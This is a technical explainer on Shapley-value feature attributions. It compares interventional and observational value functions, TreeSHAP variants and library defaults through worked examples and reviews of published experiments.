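### Two functions of correlated ±1 inputs

Let x1 and x2 each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, with correlation r. The combinations (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) each have probability (1 + r)/4, and (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) each have probability (1 − r)/4. The mean of x1·x2 is r, and the expected value of x2 given x1 is r·x1.

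The simplest case is f = x1, which ignores x2.

| Features known | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 0 | r·x2 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 | x1 |

The interventional Shapley values are x1 and 0. In the observational column, x2 changes the expected output by r·x2 if it becomes known before x1, and doesn't change it otherwise. Its attribution is the average over the two orders, r·x2/2, which leaves x1 − r·x2/2 for x1. With r = 0.8, the attributions are 0.6 and 0.4 at (1, 1), and 1.4 and −0.4 at (1, −1). The function doesn't use x2, but x2 gets credit because it carries information about x1. This is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function and x2 changes the observational value function.

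For the two-feature test function x1 + 2·x1·x2, the average output is now 2r. The interventional expected output is x1 when only x1 is known and 0 when only x2 is known, so the interventional values are

φ1 = x1 + x1·x2 − r and φ2 = x1·x2 − r

The observational values shift r·x2/2 from the first feature to the second, exactly as for f = x1. The three decompositions behind these numbers are:

| Decomposition | x1 alone | x2 alone | x1 and x2 jointly |
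|---|---|---|---|
| partial dependence | x1 − 2r | −2r | 2·x1·x2 + 2r |
| conditional expectation | x1 | r·x2 | 2·x1·x2 − 2r − r·x2 |
| generalized functional ANOVA | x1 | 0 | 2·x1·x2 − 2r |

Splitting the joint part equally gives the same Shapley values in the first and third rows, because the extra constants cancel. This agreement depends on the simple inputs, and for the product of two normal inputs, the two sets of Shapley values differ by 0.2·(x1² − x2²).

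Correlation also makes the test easier to pass. With r = 0.8, the interventional values at (1, 1) are 1.2 and 0.2, each 0.2 away from the generalized main effects of 1 and 0. The gap is also 0.2 at (−1, −1), and these two points make up 90% of the data. At the other two points the gap is 1.8, so the average is 0.36, compared with 1 for independent inputs. The interaction is just as strong in the formula, but the product x1·x2 is the same in most rows, so most of its contribution goes into the average output.

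With independent inputs, averaging a feature's attributions while holding its own value fixed gives its main effect. The same is true of the Shapley values of the generalized functional ANOVA if one averages over the cases with that value, because every interaction then averages to zero. In the test function, averaging therefore gives the main effect for the interventional values too. The observational values of x2 average r·x2/2, so a plot of them would slope upward even though x2 has no generalized main effect. For the product of normal inputs, the interventional values average 0.25·(x1² − 1), which matches none of the three curves in the first table.

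### Computing the generalized components

Until recently, the generalized functional ANOVA was hard to use as a reference because its definition gives conditions that the components must satisfy but no way to construct them. Ferrere and colleagues provide a construction for continuous inputs that range over a box, provided that the joint density is bounded and stays above some positive constant. They build the component for a set of features S from products of Legendre polynomials (a standard family of polynomials that integrate to zero), with one polynomial per feature and each product divided by the joint density of the features in S.

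Dividing by the density makes the functions orthogonal. Averaging their product over the data multiplies it by the density, which cancels the denominator and leaves an ordinary integral of polynomials. That integral is zero if S contains a feature that the other function doesn't use. The same mechanism applies to the ±1 inputs, where dividing x1·x2 by the probability of each combination gives a multiple of x1·x2 − r, the form of the interaction in the last row of the table above.

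Ferrere and colleagues prove that these functions form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one stable expansion in them, and its components can be found by regression. They keep only main effects and two-way interactions, estimate the densities from data and fit the coefficients by least squares. They present this estimator as a proof of concept and leave its statistical accuracy to later work. The density condition also rules out inputs with hard constraints, such as a minimum that can never exceed a maximum.

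They compared the exact main effects of a known function with several explanation methods. The function had three inputs between −1 and 1, with a correlation of 1/6 between each pair. Their definitions simplify to main effects of 5·(x1³ − x1) and 3·x2² + 2·x2 − 1, plus an interaction of x1 and x2. The third input had no effect. They ran KernelSHAP directly on the function and TreeSHAP on boosted trees fitted to it, and explained 10,000 points. In their plots, the attributions from both methods closely followed the exact curves for x1 and x2 and stayed near zero for x3.

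The plots are weaker evidence than they look. The interaction accounts for only about 7% of the output's variance, so half of it could hardly move the attributions far from the main effects. Exact interventional values for x3 are also zero at any correlation, so that result was certain in advance. A second example used transformed normal inputs with an underlying correlation of 0.5, and the curves again agreed. Ferrere and colleagues judged both comparisons by eye and gave no error figures.

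Ferrere and colleagues ranked the features of five real datasets twice, by the average absolute size of their estimated main effects and by the average absolute size of their SHAP values. The rank correlations averaged 0.91 for TreeSHAP and 0.93 for KernelSHAP. The lowest was 0.76, for TreeSHAP on bicycle rentals, where the day of the week had 1.5% of the total importance by main effects but 9.9% by TreeSHAP. An interaction with the hour would explain this, since commuters make weekday rentals peak at different times from weekend rentals. They caution that agreement between global rankings doesn't show that individual attributions agree or that either ranking is right.

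### Additive functions

For functions without interactions, the choice of value function has a clear consequence. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional Shapley values recover an additive function exactly, however strongly its inputs depend on each other. If f is a sum of terms gᵢ(xᵢ), then learning feature i replaces the average of gᵢ by its actual value, whatever else is already known. Every order therefore gives the same change, and

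φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ

The calculation does not use the correlations between inputs. For example, Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on US census data about commuting and ran KernelSHAP on it with default settings. The attributions for one feature lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned for that feature.

Observational values lack this property. Bordt and von Luxburg's counterexample is x1 + x2, where the inputs are normal with mean zero and correlation r. The observational value of x1 is (1 + r/2)·x1 − (r/2)·x2. When r = 0.8, at the point (0, 1), x1 equals its mean and adds nothing to the output, but its attribution is −0.4. The attribution also depends on x2, so no curve in x1 alone can describe it.

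Fumagalli and colleagues tested three value functions on correlated data: interventional, observational and a single baseline at each feature's average. They drew four normal inputs with variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The fourth input had no effect on the output. They generated 10,000 rows from each of three formulas, added a little noise and fitted linear models that contained exactly the right terms. The fits explained more than 99% of the variance, so errors in the fitted model had almost no effect on the results. For the observational values, they used the true conditional distributions. They explained the prediction at the point where all four inputs equal 1 and repeated the procedure 30 times.

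Their additive formula was 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x3. The exact Shapley values at that point follow from the normal distribution:

| Correlation | Interventional: x1, x2, x3 | Interventional: x4 | Observational: x1, x2, x3 | Observational: x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each | 0 | 2 each | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 each | 0 | 1.68 each | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 2 each | 0 | 1.53 each | 1.41 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused input x4 gets almost as much credit as each input in the formula. A tester who compared these values with the formula's terms would count x4 as a serious false discovery, even if the model were perfect and the computation exact.

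The second formula added x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3. Fumagalli and colleagues found that learning any one input first, even the unused x4, now raised the observational expected output by about the same amount. At a correlation of 0.9, the exact increases are 6.5 for each of x1, x2 and x3, and 6.4 for x4. Learning an input last hardly changed the expected output, because most of the information it could add was already available from the other three.

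The interventional values also changed with the correlation, because the average of x1·x2 equals the correlation. At this point, the values for x1 and x2 each fall by half the correlation, and the value for x3 stays at 7/3. Fumagalli and colleagues write that the Shapley value of x3 changes as well. The change in expected output when x3 comes first does depend on the correlation, but this effect cancels when averaged over all orders. The single-baseline values didn't depend on the correlation.

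### Queries at points that rarely occur

The usual objection to interventional values is that they require the function's output for unrealistic combinations of inputs. With ±1 inputs and r = 0.9, only 5% of the rows with x1 = 1 have x2 = −1, but computing the interventional expected output for x1 = 1 means setting x2 to −1 half the time.

The weights can cause problems for known functions as well as fitted models, even though a known function returns the correct output everywhere. Suppose a function returns 100 if x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, and 0 otherwise, and that r = 0.98. It returns 100 in one row out of 200, so its average output is 0.5. At (1, 1), the output is 0.

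| Value function | Attribution of x1 at (1, 1) | Attribution of x2 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 24.75 | −25.25 |
| observational | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Both rows add up to −0.5, as efficiency requires. The interventional values are correct for the formula, since x2 = 1 keeps the output from jumping to 100. But a user looking at an ordinary case sees two large attributions that come from a combination of inputs almost nobody has. Someone studying how the output varies in the population would find the observational values more informative.

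### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which value function an explanation should use. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) argue for the interventional one on causal grounds. They reason that a model computes its output from the numbers it receives, and setting one of them doesn't change the others. An explanation should therefore draw the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, even if the real-world quantities behind them are related. If a bank's model is f = x1, an applicant can't change its decision by changing x2 alone, so the observational value function would mislead them by crediting x2 with r·x2/2.

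In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) likewise object that observational values can give credit to features the function doesn't use. These values also depend on how many related columns the dataset has. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, each gets half the credit for f = x1, and adding a second copy reduces each share to a third, although the function hasn't changed. Sundararajan and Najmi favor a single baseline, which avoids these problems, but the attributions then depend on which baseline is chosen.

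The best argument for observational Shapley values is that they depend only on how the function behaves where there are data, so they don't change when two models differ only at impossible points. For example, if x1 and x2 are always equal, no dataset can distinguish the function x1 from the function x2. Interventional values give all the credit to x1 for the first function and to x2 for the second, while observational values give each input half the credit for both functions.

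In Chen and colleagues' example of cancer biologists using a Lasso, interventional values miss a gene that drives the response if the Lasso has dropped it. The gene's observational value is positive or negative depending on the gene's level, so the gene at least appears on the list of candidates. But that value is r·x2/2 whether the dropped gene drives the response or is only correlated with one that does, so the list can also include genes that don't drive the response.

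Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on the application. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, however, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) find mathematical problems with both value functions and argue that repairing them calls for further assumptions, such as a causal model of the features. Practice is also divided. KernelSHAP normally estimates interventional values, while Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, describe the observational version as standard.

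Interventional Shapley values are better suited than observational ones to testing whether attributions recover a known function. They are exact for additive functions and zero for unused inputs, whereas observational values have neither property when inputs are correlated. Observational values measure how much learning a feature's value changes the best prediction of the output, so they should be compared with the conditional-expectation decomposition. Comparing them with the terms of the formula would count differences in definition as errors.

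### Estimating observational values

Observational values are also harder to compute, because each coalition needs its own conditional expectation. One can estimate it by drawing the unknown features from an estimated conditional distribution, or by training a regression model to predict the function's output from the known features. The regression approach works because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the conditional expectation. With eight features, this approach takes 254 regressions.

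Olsen and Christensen tested whether TabPFN could do this. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. It takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without further training, so one can reuse it for every coalition.

They simulated eight normally distributed features whose correlation was ρ for neighbors, ρ² for features two places apart, and so on, with ρ equal to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The generating function combined a cosine of each feature with nonlinear interactions between x1 and x2 and between x3 and x4. They fitted a smooth model with matching interaction terms to 1,000 noisy rows and explained its predictions at 250 new points. Because they knew the input distribution, they could calculate the fitted model's true observational Shapley values to any precision. They measured error as the average absolute difference between the estimated and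 true values over the eight features.

Methods that assumed normal inputs had the smallest errors when the inputs were normal, but they became notably worse when Olsen and Christensen switched to a skewed distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that learn to generate the missing features were more accurate than TabPFN when ρ was 0, about as accurate at 0.3, and less accurate at 0.5 and 0.9. A single TabPFN predictor took 64 seconds for the whole task, and averaging eight of them brought no meaningful gain.

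TabPFN did poorly when a single copy handled every coalition by treating the unknown features as missing values. Olsen and Christensen suspect that its training data contained few tables with entire columns missing. TabPFN also did worse when the model to be explained was a random forest, whose output changes in steps.

The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the squared difference between each estimated v(S) and the model's output, averaged over coalitions and test points. The table shows results for four of their five datasets.

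| Dataset | Average correlation | Interventional filling | Best other method | TabPFN, one regression per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all features | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |

The model for the wine data was a random forest, and random forest regressions estimated its values best. On the fifth dataset, which had 14 features and a tree-based model, TabPFN was slightly less accurate than the tree-based regressions but took about three days, compared with 35 for the regressions.

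The large errors in the third column don't show which value function to use. The conditional expectation minimizes this score by definition, so any method that estimates interventional values must score worse when the features are correlated and the function depends on them. Even perfect observational values would score above zero, because the known features rarely determine the output completely.

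A tester who has chosen the input distribution can avoid this estimation problem. If the inputs take only a few values, the tester can weight each combination by its conditional probability. For normal inputs, the conditional distributions have exact formulas, which Fumagalli and colleagues used in their experiment. Apart from sampling error in the averages, any gap between the observational values and the terms of the known function's formula then comes from the definition of the value function.

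## Reading the values off a known tree: TreeSHAP

A tester who runs TreeSHAP on a hand-written decision tree does not fit a model or sample coalitions. Any difference from the exact Shapley values must therefore come from how the algorithm averages over unknown features, from the background sample, or from rounding.

TreeSHAP has two variants. The original, path-dependent variant from 2018 averages over unknown features using row counts stored in the tree. Lundberg and colleagues added an interventional variant in 2020, which uses a background sample instead. Both compute values for each tree in an ensemble and add them up, as the additivity axiom allows. Both give exactly zero to a feature that no tree splits on.

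### The path-dependent algorithm

A trained tree records how many training rows reached each of its nodes. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, set out how the path-dependent variant uses these counts to get the expected output for a coalition S at a point x:

1. Start at the root.
2. If the node splits on a feature in S, follow the branch that x takes.
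3. If it splits on any other feature, follow both branches and weight each by its share of the training rows that reached the node.
4. Multiply the value of each leaf reached by the weights along its path, and add up the products.

The AND rule (1 if x1 and x2 both equal 1, otherwise 0) now has inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and have a correlation of 0.8. Twenty rows reproduce this distribution exactly: nine with (1, 1), nine with (−1, −1), one with (1, −1) and one with (−1, 1).

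Suppose the tree splits on x1 first. Ten rows go each way, and of the ten with x1 = 1, nine also have x2 = 1. At the point (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

| Features known | Calculation | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Learning x1 adds 0.45 if x1 comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.475. Learning x2 adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.075. If the tree splits on x2 first, the attributions swap, and x1 gets 0.075. Both trees return the same output everywhere, and their first splits separate the data equally well, so a training program would choose between them by its tie-breaking rule.

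TreeSHAP computes these values without going through the coalitions one by one. In the tree that splits on x1 first, only one leaf has a nonzero value. Its contribution to v(S) is a product with one factor per feature. The factor is 1 if the feature is known and the branch's share of rows if it is unknown (0.5 for x1 and 0.9 for x2). The original algorithm keeps running totals of these products for each coalition size as it moves down the tree.

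Some newer algorithms replace the totals with an integral. If each of the other features is known with probability t, averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives every coalition its Shapley weight. For x1, multiplying (1 − 0.5) by the average of 0.9 + 0.1·t, which is 0.95, again gives 0.475. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) prove in *QuadraSHAP* that with d factors, evaluating the integrand at d/2 well-chosen points (rounded up) gives the exact integral. Here a single point, t = 0.5, is enough.

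The choice of method can affect accuracy. Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* that rounding errors changed the order of the top ten features for one model with trees only four levels deep. In an artificial example with very lopsided trees, the errors made the result useless at a depth of about 50. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, switched to an integral-based method in June 2026 for numerical stability and speed, according to its release notes for version 3.3.0 (2026).

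### The interventional algorithm

The interventional variant ignores the stored counts. It compares x with each background row z:

1. Send x and z down the tree together.
2. Where they take the same branch, follow it.
3. Where they part, follow both branches. On the branch of x, add the feature to a list K of features that must be known. On the branch of z, add it to a list U of features that must be unknown. If a listed feature comes up again, follow x if it is in K and z if it is in U.
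4. At a leaf with value c, give each feature in K the amount c·(k − 1)!·u!/(k + u)! and each feature in U the amount −c·k!·(u − 1)!/(k + u)!, where k and u are the lengths of the lists.
5. Add up the amounts from all leaves, and average the totals over the background rows.

The fractions in step 4 are shares of the possible feature orders. A coalition reaches the leaf only if it contains all of K and none of U. A feature in K therefore makes the leaf reachable when it comes after the rest of K but before everything in U. A feature in U makes the leaf unreachable when it comes after all of K but before the rest of U. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that the algorithm works.

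For the AND rule at (1, 1), each background row produces simple values:

| Background row | Share of rows | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| −1, 1 | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| weighted average | | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The result depends only on the function's outputs, so it is the same whichever feature the tree splits on first. With independent inputs, both variants give each feature 0.375 for either tree, as in the earlier AND example.

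Filom and colleagues prove that the values from both variants are constant within each cell of the grid formed by a tree's thresholds, so a tester needs to check only one point per cell. The AND tree has four cells, so four points cover the whole function.

### Why the order of the splits matters

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, trace the problem to the branch shares. In their example, a tree splits on x1 < 0, then on x2 < 1, then on x4 < 3, and the known features are x1 = −2 and x4 = 0. The observational expected output requires the probability that x2 < 1 given both values. TreeSHAP instead uses the share of rows with x2 < 1 among all training rows that reached the node, which are those with x1 < 0. This share reflects that x1 is negative, but not that it equals −2. It also ignores x4, because the tree splits on x4 only further down.

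In the AND tree that splits on x1 first, the path-dependent expected output is 0.9 when only x1 is known, which matches the observational value, and 0.5 when only x2 is known, which matches the interventional value. The path-dependent method therefore mixes the two value functions, and the order of the splits determines how. At (1, 1), the attribution of the feature at the root is too high by a quarter of the correlation, and the other feature's is too low by the same amount, so a correlation of 0.3 produces an error of 0.075 in each.

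Filom and colleagues say the path-dependent variant was meant to estimate observational values, while Karczmarz and colleagues treat it as an approximation to interventional values. In the AND example it matches neither, since the observational values are also 0.275 each.

The two-feature test function x1 + 2·x1·x2 separates the candidates. As a tree, it has four leaves with the values 3, −1, −3 and 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the attributions at (1, 1) are:

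| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| observational | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| path-dependent, tree splits on x1 first | 2 | −0.6 |
| path-dependent, tree splits on x2 first | 0 | 1.4 |

Each of the four rows adds up to 1.4, the output minus its average. The additivity check in the shap package, which compares the sum of the attributions with the model's output, therefore can't reveal the error.

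Path-dependent values can also credit a feature that the function doesn't use. A tree can compute f = x1 by splitting on x2 and then on x1 in both branches. At (1, 1), x2 still gets 0.4, the same as its observational value. Removing the redundant split on x2 reduces x2's attribution to zero without changing any prediction.

### A theorem about identical trees

Liu and colleagues prove that such errors can persist even as the number of rows grows without limit, with the path-dependent values staying a fixed distance from the exact interventional value. They also prove that two trees with identical predictions can have different path-dependent values at the same point under the same input distribution.

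The proof is an example. Each of two features is either low or high. Both are low in 20% of rows and both are high in 60%, and each mixed combination makes up 10%. The function returns 10 if the features match and −5 if they don't. At a point where both are low, the expected outputs and attributions are:

| | Path-dependent, x1 first | Path-dependent, x2 first | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
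| nothing known | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| x1 known | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x2 known | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| both known | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| attribution of x1 | 4.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| attribution of x2 | −1.25 | 4.25 | 1.5 |

The attribution of x1 is positive for one tree and negative for the other, although the trees compute the same function. Among rows where x1 is low, x2 is low two-thirds of the time, compared with 30% overall. The tree that splits on x1 first uses the two-thirds figure, so more data would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the difference in sign.

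The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are, so Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2. They drew normal inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and added noise with variance 1. They generated 100 datasets of 500 rows and 100 of 5,000 rows, and trained an XGBoost model on each, with settings tuned by cross-validation. They compared the estimated attributions of x1 with the exact interventional values of the same fitted model, so errors in the model didn't count against either method.

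The interventional estimates used 50, 100 or 500 background rows, and also 5,000 for the larger datasets. Their mean squared error fell substantially as the background sample grew, but the error of the path-dependent values did not shrink with more data. In a version with eight inputs, the path-dependent values were noticeably worse when the correlation between each pair of inputs was 0.7. Even with uncorrelated inputs, they were less accurate than interventional values based on all the rows. The lower nodes of a tree contain only the rows that reached them, so their branch shares are noisier than shares from the full sample.

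### A change in the ranking

Filom and colleagues show that the choice between equivalent trees can change which feature comes out on top. Their function has two inputs and three output values:

| Region | Share of data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 negative, x2 negative | 33% | 2.03 |
| x1 positive, x2 negative | 1% | 2.03 |
| x1 negative, x2 positive | 27% | 1 |
| x1 positive, x2 positive | 39% | 2 |

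One tree splits on x2 first and the other on x1. In the region with an output of 1, the attributions follow from the shares:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| path-dependent, tree splits on x2 first | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| path-dependent, tree splits on x1 first | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| interventional, either tree | −0.40 | −0.35 |

By absolute size, x1 ranks higher in the first tree and x2 ranks higher in the second. Ranking by signed values, as Filom and colleagues do, also reverses the order between the trees. The region contains 27% of the data, so the top feature differs between the trees for at least that share of cases. Filom and colleagues, who worked at a financial services company, point out that US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision.

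Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that training could produce either tree. The variance that remains after the first split is 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other, so a slightly different training sample could change which one training picks.

### Costs

Karczmarz and colleagues give formulas for the computation needed to explain one prediction, in terms of the number of trees T, leaves per tree L, depth D and background rows R. The last column gives the results for 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, ignoring constant factors.

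| Method | Cost grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| path-dependent, original | T·L·D² | 1.2 million steps |
| path-dependent, Karczmarz and colleagues' version | T·L·D | 0.2 million |
| interventional, 100 background rows | T·L·R | 3.2 million |
| interventional, 1,000 background rows | T·L·R | 32 million |

Liu and colleagues measured running times on a model with seven features and 20 trees of depth 5. They used the same rows as the background sample and as the points to explain. With 1,000 rows, a direct calculation took 217 seconds, interventional TreeSHAP 4.9 seconds and path-dependent TreeSHAP 0.016 seconds. With 8,000 rows, the times rose to 13,722, 295 and 0.09 seconds.

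Interventional TreeSHAP slows down so much because it compares every point with every background row. Newer methods avoid this by sending the background rows through each tree once and storing the results to use for every point. Liu and colleagues' own method, FastPD, and an algorithm by Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) each took 1.26 seconds for the 8,000 rows. Both give the same values as interventional TreeSHAP with the same background sample.

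### What the libraries do by default

According to the SHAP documentation, the shap package's tree explainer has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47, released in March 2025. This setting selects the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent variant otherwise. Two users who explain the same model can therefore get different attributions because only one of them supplied data.

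Other libraries tend to use the path-dependent variant. Liu and colleagues note that XGBoost and LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, use it for their built-in SHAP values. It is also the default in shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values and interactions, where users can select the interventional variant instead.

The shap documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows, but the SHAP class that holds the background data keeps at most 100 by default, drawn at random from any larger set. A tester who passes in 5,000 rows will get attributions based on 100 of them unless they raise the limit, max_samples. Versions before 0.52 subsampled the rows without notice, but SHAP now logs a message, according to its *Release notes* (2026).

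A subsample of 100 rows adds noise. In the AND example at (1, 1), the attributions computed from single background rows have a standard deviation of 0.29, so 100 random rows give a typical error of about 0.03. This is much smaller than the path-dependent error of 0.2, but it could hide a small mismatch. Passing in the 20 rows that exactly reproduce the distribution avoids this sampling error. For functions without such a sample, Liu and colleagues suggest doubling the background sample, for example from 100 to 200 rows, and checking whether the results change.

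The output scale can also cause a mismatch. For an XGBoost classifier, shap explains the log odds by default, not the probability. A function that is additive in log odds generally has interactions on the probability scale, so the tester must derive the true components on the scale that shap explains. The shap package can explain probabilities, but only with the interventional variant.

### The case for the path-dependent variant

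Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the counts stored in the trees, so, as Karczmarz and colleagues note, it doesn't need the training data, which may be confidential or no longer available. It is also much faster than the interventional variant when there are many predictions to explain. If the features are independent, the two variants target the same values, but the path-dependent one uses counts from all the training rows, while the interventional one uses a subsample of 100.

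Real features are rarely independent, however, and the path-dependent calculation can then lose more accuracy than a small background sample would. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 real datasets and measured the importance of each main effect and interaction by its average absolute size. They compared each method with the results from the full background sample, looking at the components that any method ranked in the top five. The path-dependent calculation was off by more than 30% for at least one of these components in 33 datasets, compared with 18 datasets for a background sample of 50 rows and nine for 100 rows. A small background sample is therefore usually the better choice when any data are available.

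The counts stored in a tree are sometimes enough to calculate interventional values without data. The four-leaf tree for the two-feature test function records the share of every combination of feature values, so its counts alone give the correct values of 1.2 and 0.2. But the AND tree that splits on x1 first never splits the rows with x1 = −1 on x2, so its counts don't show how often x2 equals 1 overall, which the interventional calculation needs.

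Filom and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for CatBoost, a library whose trees use the same feature and threshold for every split at a given depth. The leaf counts of such a tree give the share of training rows with each combination of split outcomes. The algorithm uses these shares to compute exact interventional values relative to the whole training set, and stores each leaf's values in a table. Explaining a new prediction then only requires finding its leaf in each tree and adding up the stored values. For these models, users no longer need to choose path-dependent values because they lack a background sample.

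## Explaining a fitted model when the generating function is the target

Researchers who want to know which genes drive a drug response can't query the generating function. They fit a model and explain that instead, so even exactly computed attributions include the model's errors.

A fitted model equals the generating function plus an error function, which is the model's output minus the generating function's output at each input. By the additivity axiom, the model's attribution for a feature is the generating function's attribution plus the error function's attribution, if all three use the same background sample. If the inputs are independent, the error function's attribution is its main effect for that feature, plus half of each two-way interaction involving the feature, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on.

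When the inputs are independent, the mean squared errors of the individual features' attributions add up to no more than the model's mean squared error. But a model that is accurate overall can still produce badly wrong attributions for a feature with a weak effect, because that effect accounts for little of the output's variance.

### Steps, shrinkage and invented interactions

Trees approximate smooth curves with steps. If a tree represents the term 10·x4 in Friedman's benchmark function with eight equal steps, the attribution of x4 stays flat over an eighth of the range and then jumps by 1.25, so it differs from the true value by up to 0.625. Ensembles have smaller steps because their trees split at different thresholds.

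Regularization, which constrains a model to keep it from fitting noise, tends to make effects too small. Boosting usually adds only a fraction of each new tree's prediction. If that fraction is 10% and each tree could fit the remaining error perfectly, 20 trees would recover 88% of every effect, and every attribution would be 12% too small. If the features are independent and standardized, a Lasso instead shrinks each coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Coefficients of 3 and 0.4 might become 2.6 and 0, so the weaker feature drops out of the model.

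A fitted model can also contain interactions that the generating function lacks. For example, suppose the generating function is x1 + x2, with independent inputs equal to +1 or −1, and the fitted model is a tree limited to three leaves. The tree splits on x1, then on x2 only where x1 = 1. Where x1 = −1, it returns the average output, −1. The tree therefore computes x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x1·x2. The missing split on x2 where x1 = −1 halves the main effect of x2 and creates an interaction.

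| x1, x2 | True attributions | Attributions of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.25 and 0.75 |
| 1, −1 | 1 and −1 | 0.75 and −0.75 |
| −1, 1 | −1 and 1 | −1.25 and 0.25 |
| −1, −1 | −1 and −1 | −0.75 and −0.25 |

Averaging the tree's attributions over the other feature gives x1 and 0.5·x2. This removes the spurious interaction but leaves the effect of x2 at half its true size.

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, ran the same explanation methods on known functions and on models fitted to 3,000 slightly noisy rows to measure interactions that the functions don't contain. For an additive function, every pair of features scored exactly zero on the function itself. On the fitted models, the largest score for any pair was 4% to 7% of the output's standard deviation for a random forest, 4% to 5% for XGBoost and 1% to 2% for a neural network, depending on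 the method.

Oh also labeled each feature by how it acted in a prediction, for example on its own or only in combination with others. When each label was decided by a majority across single background rows, the fitted models' labels matched the true function's in only 42% to 52% of cases. This was because the steps in fitted models make features appear to interact in individual rows. Averaging over the background rows and ignoring small effects raised agreement to 95%.

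### Where the data are sparse

The limit on attribution errors fails when inputs are correlated. Suppose two ±1 inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so that only 2.5% of rows have x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. A model has little data for that combination and predicts a value that is too high by 1, but its output is correct everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.16, but the interventional attributions at (1, 1) shift by 0.24 for x1 and −0.26 for x2, and those at (−1, −1) shift by similar amounts. These two combinations make up 95% of the rows. The observational attributions there shift by less than 0.04.

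Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated expected outputs converge to those of the generating function if the model's largest error at any input shrinks to zero. If no error exceeds ε, no interventional attribution is off by more than 2ε. Test data can't confirm that errors are this small for combinations of inputs that never occur. When the generating function is the target, Liu and colleagues recommend using a fitted model's curves for exploration and supplementing them with other statistical estimators. One option is a doubly robust estimator, which combines two models and stays valid if either is correct.

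When correlated features carry almost the same information, a model can also use any of them to make its predictions. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* with bicycle rental data, in which temperature and "feeling temperature" have a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the recorded rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained a neural network. A bump appeared in the curves for both features, although the change depended only on temperature.

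In boosted trees, chance can affect which of several correlated features the model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that the first feature chosen from a correlated group gains a lasting advantage, because each new tree fits the errors that earlier trees left. They simulated five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, one feature's share of the group's SHAP importance kept growing. When they averaged the SHAP values of independently trained models with the same total number of trees, the share stayed flat.

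Averaging also made feature rankings more repeatable. At a correlation of 0.9, the stability score was 0.958 for the best single model, 0.938 for one very large model and about 0.978 for averages over independent models. On a breast cancer dataset, the score rose from 0.376 for the best single model to 0.925 for Caraker and colleagues' averaging method. Shapley values are additive, so averaging the attributions of several models gives the attributions of the averaged model. Averaging therefore reduces arbitrary differences between fits but not errors that all the models share, such as shrinkage.

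### Computing the same attributions twice

A tester who knows the generating function can measure all these errors by fitting the model several times and subtracting the function's exact attributions from each fitted model's attributions. Both sets of attributions must use the same background sample, points and value function. If the inputs are independent, averaging a feature's differences while holding its value fixed separates errors in its main effect from errors in its interactions.

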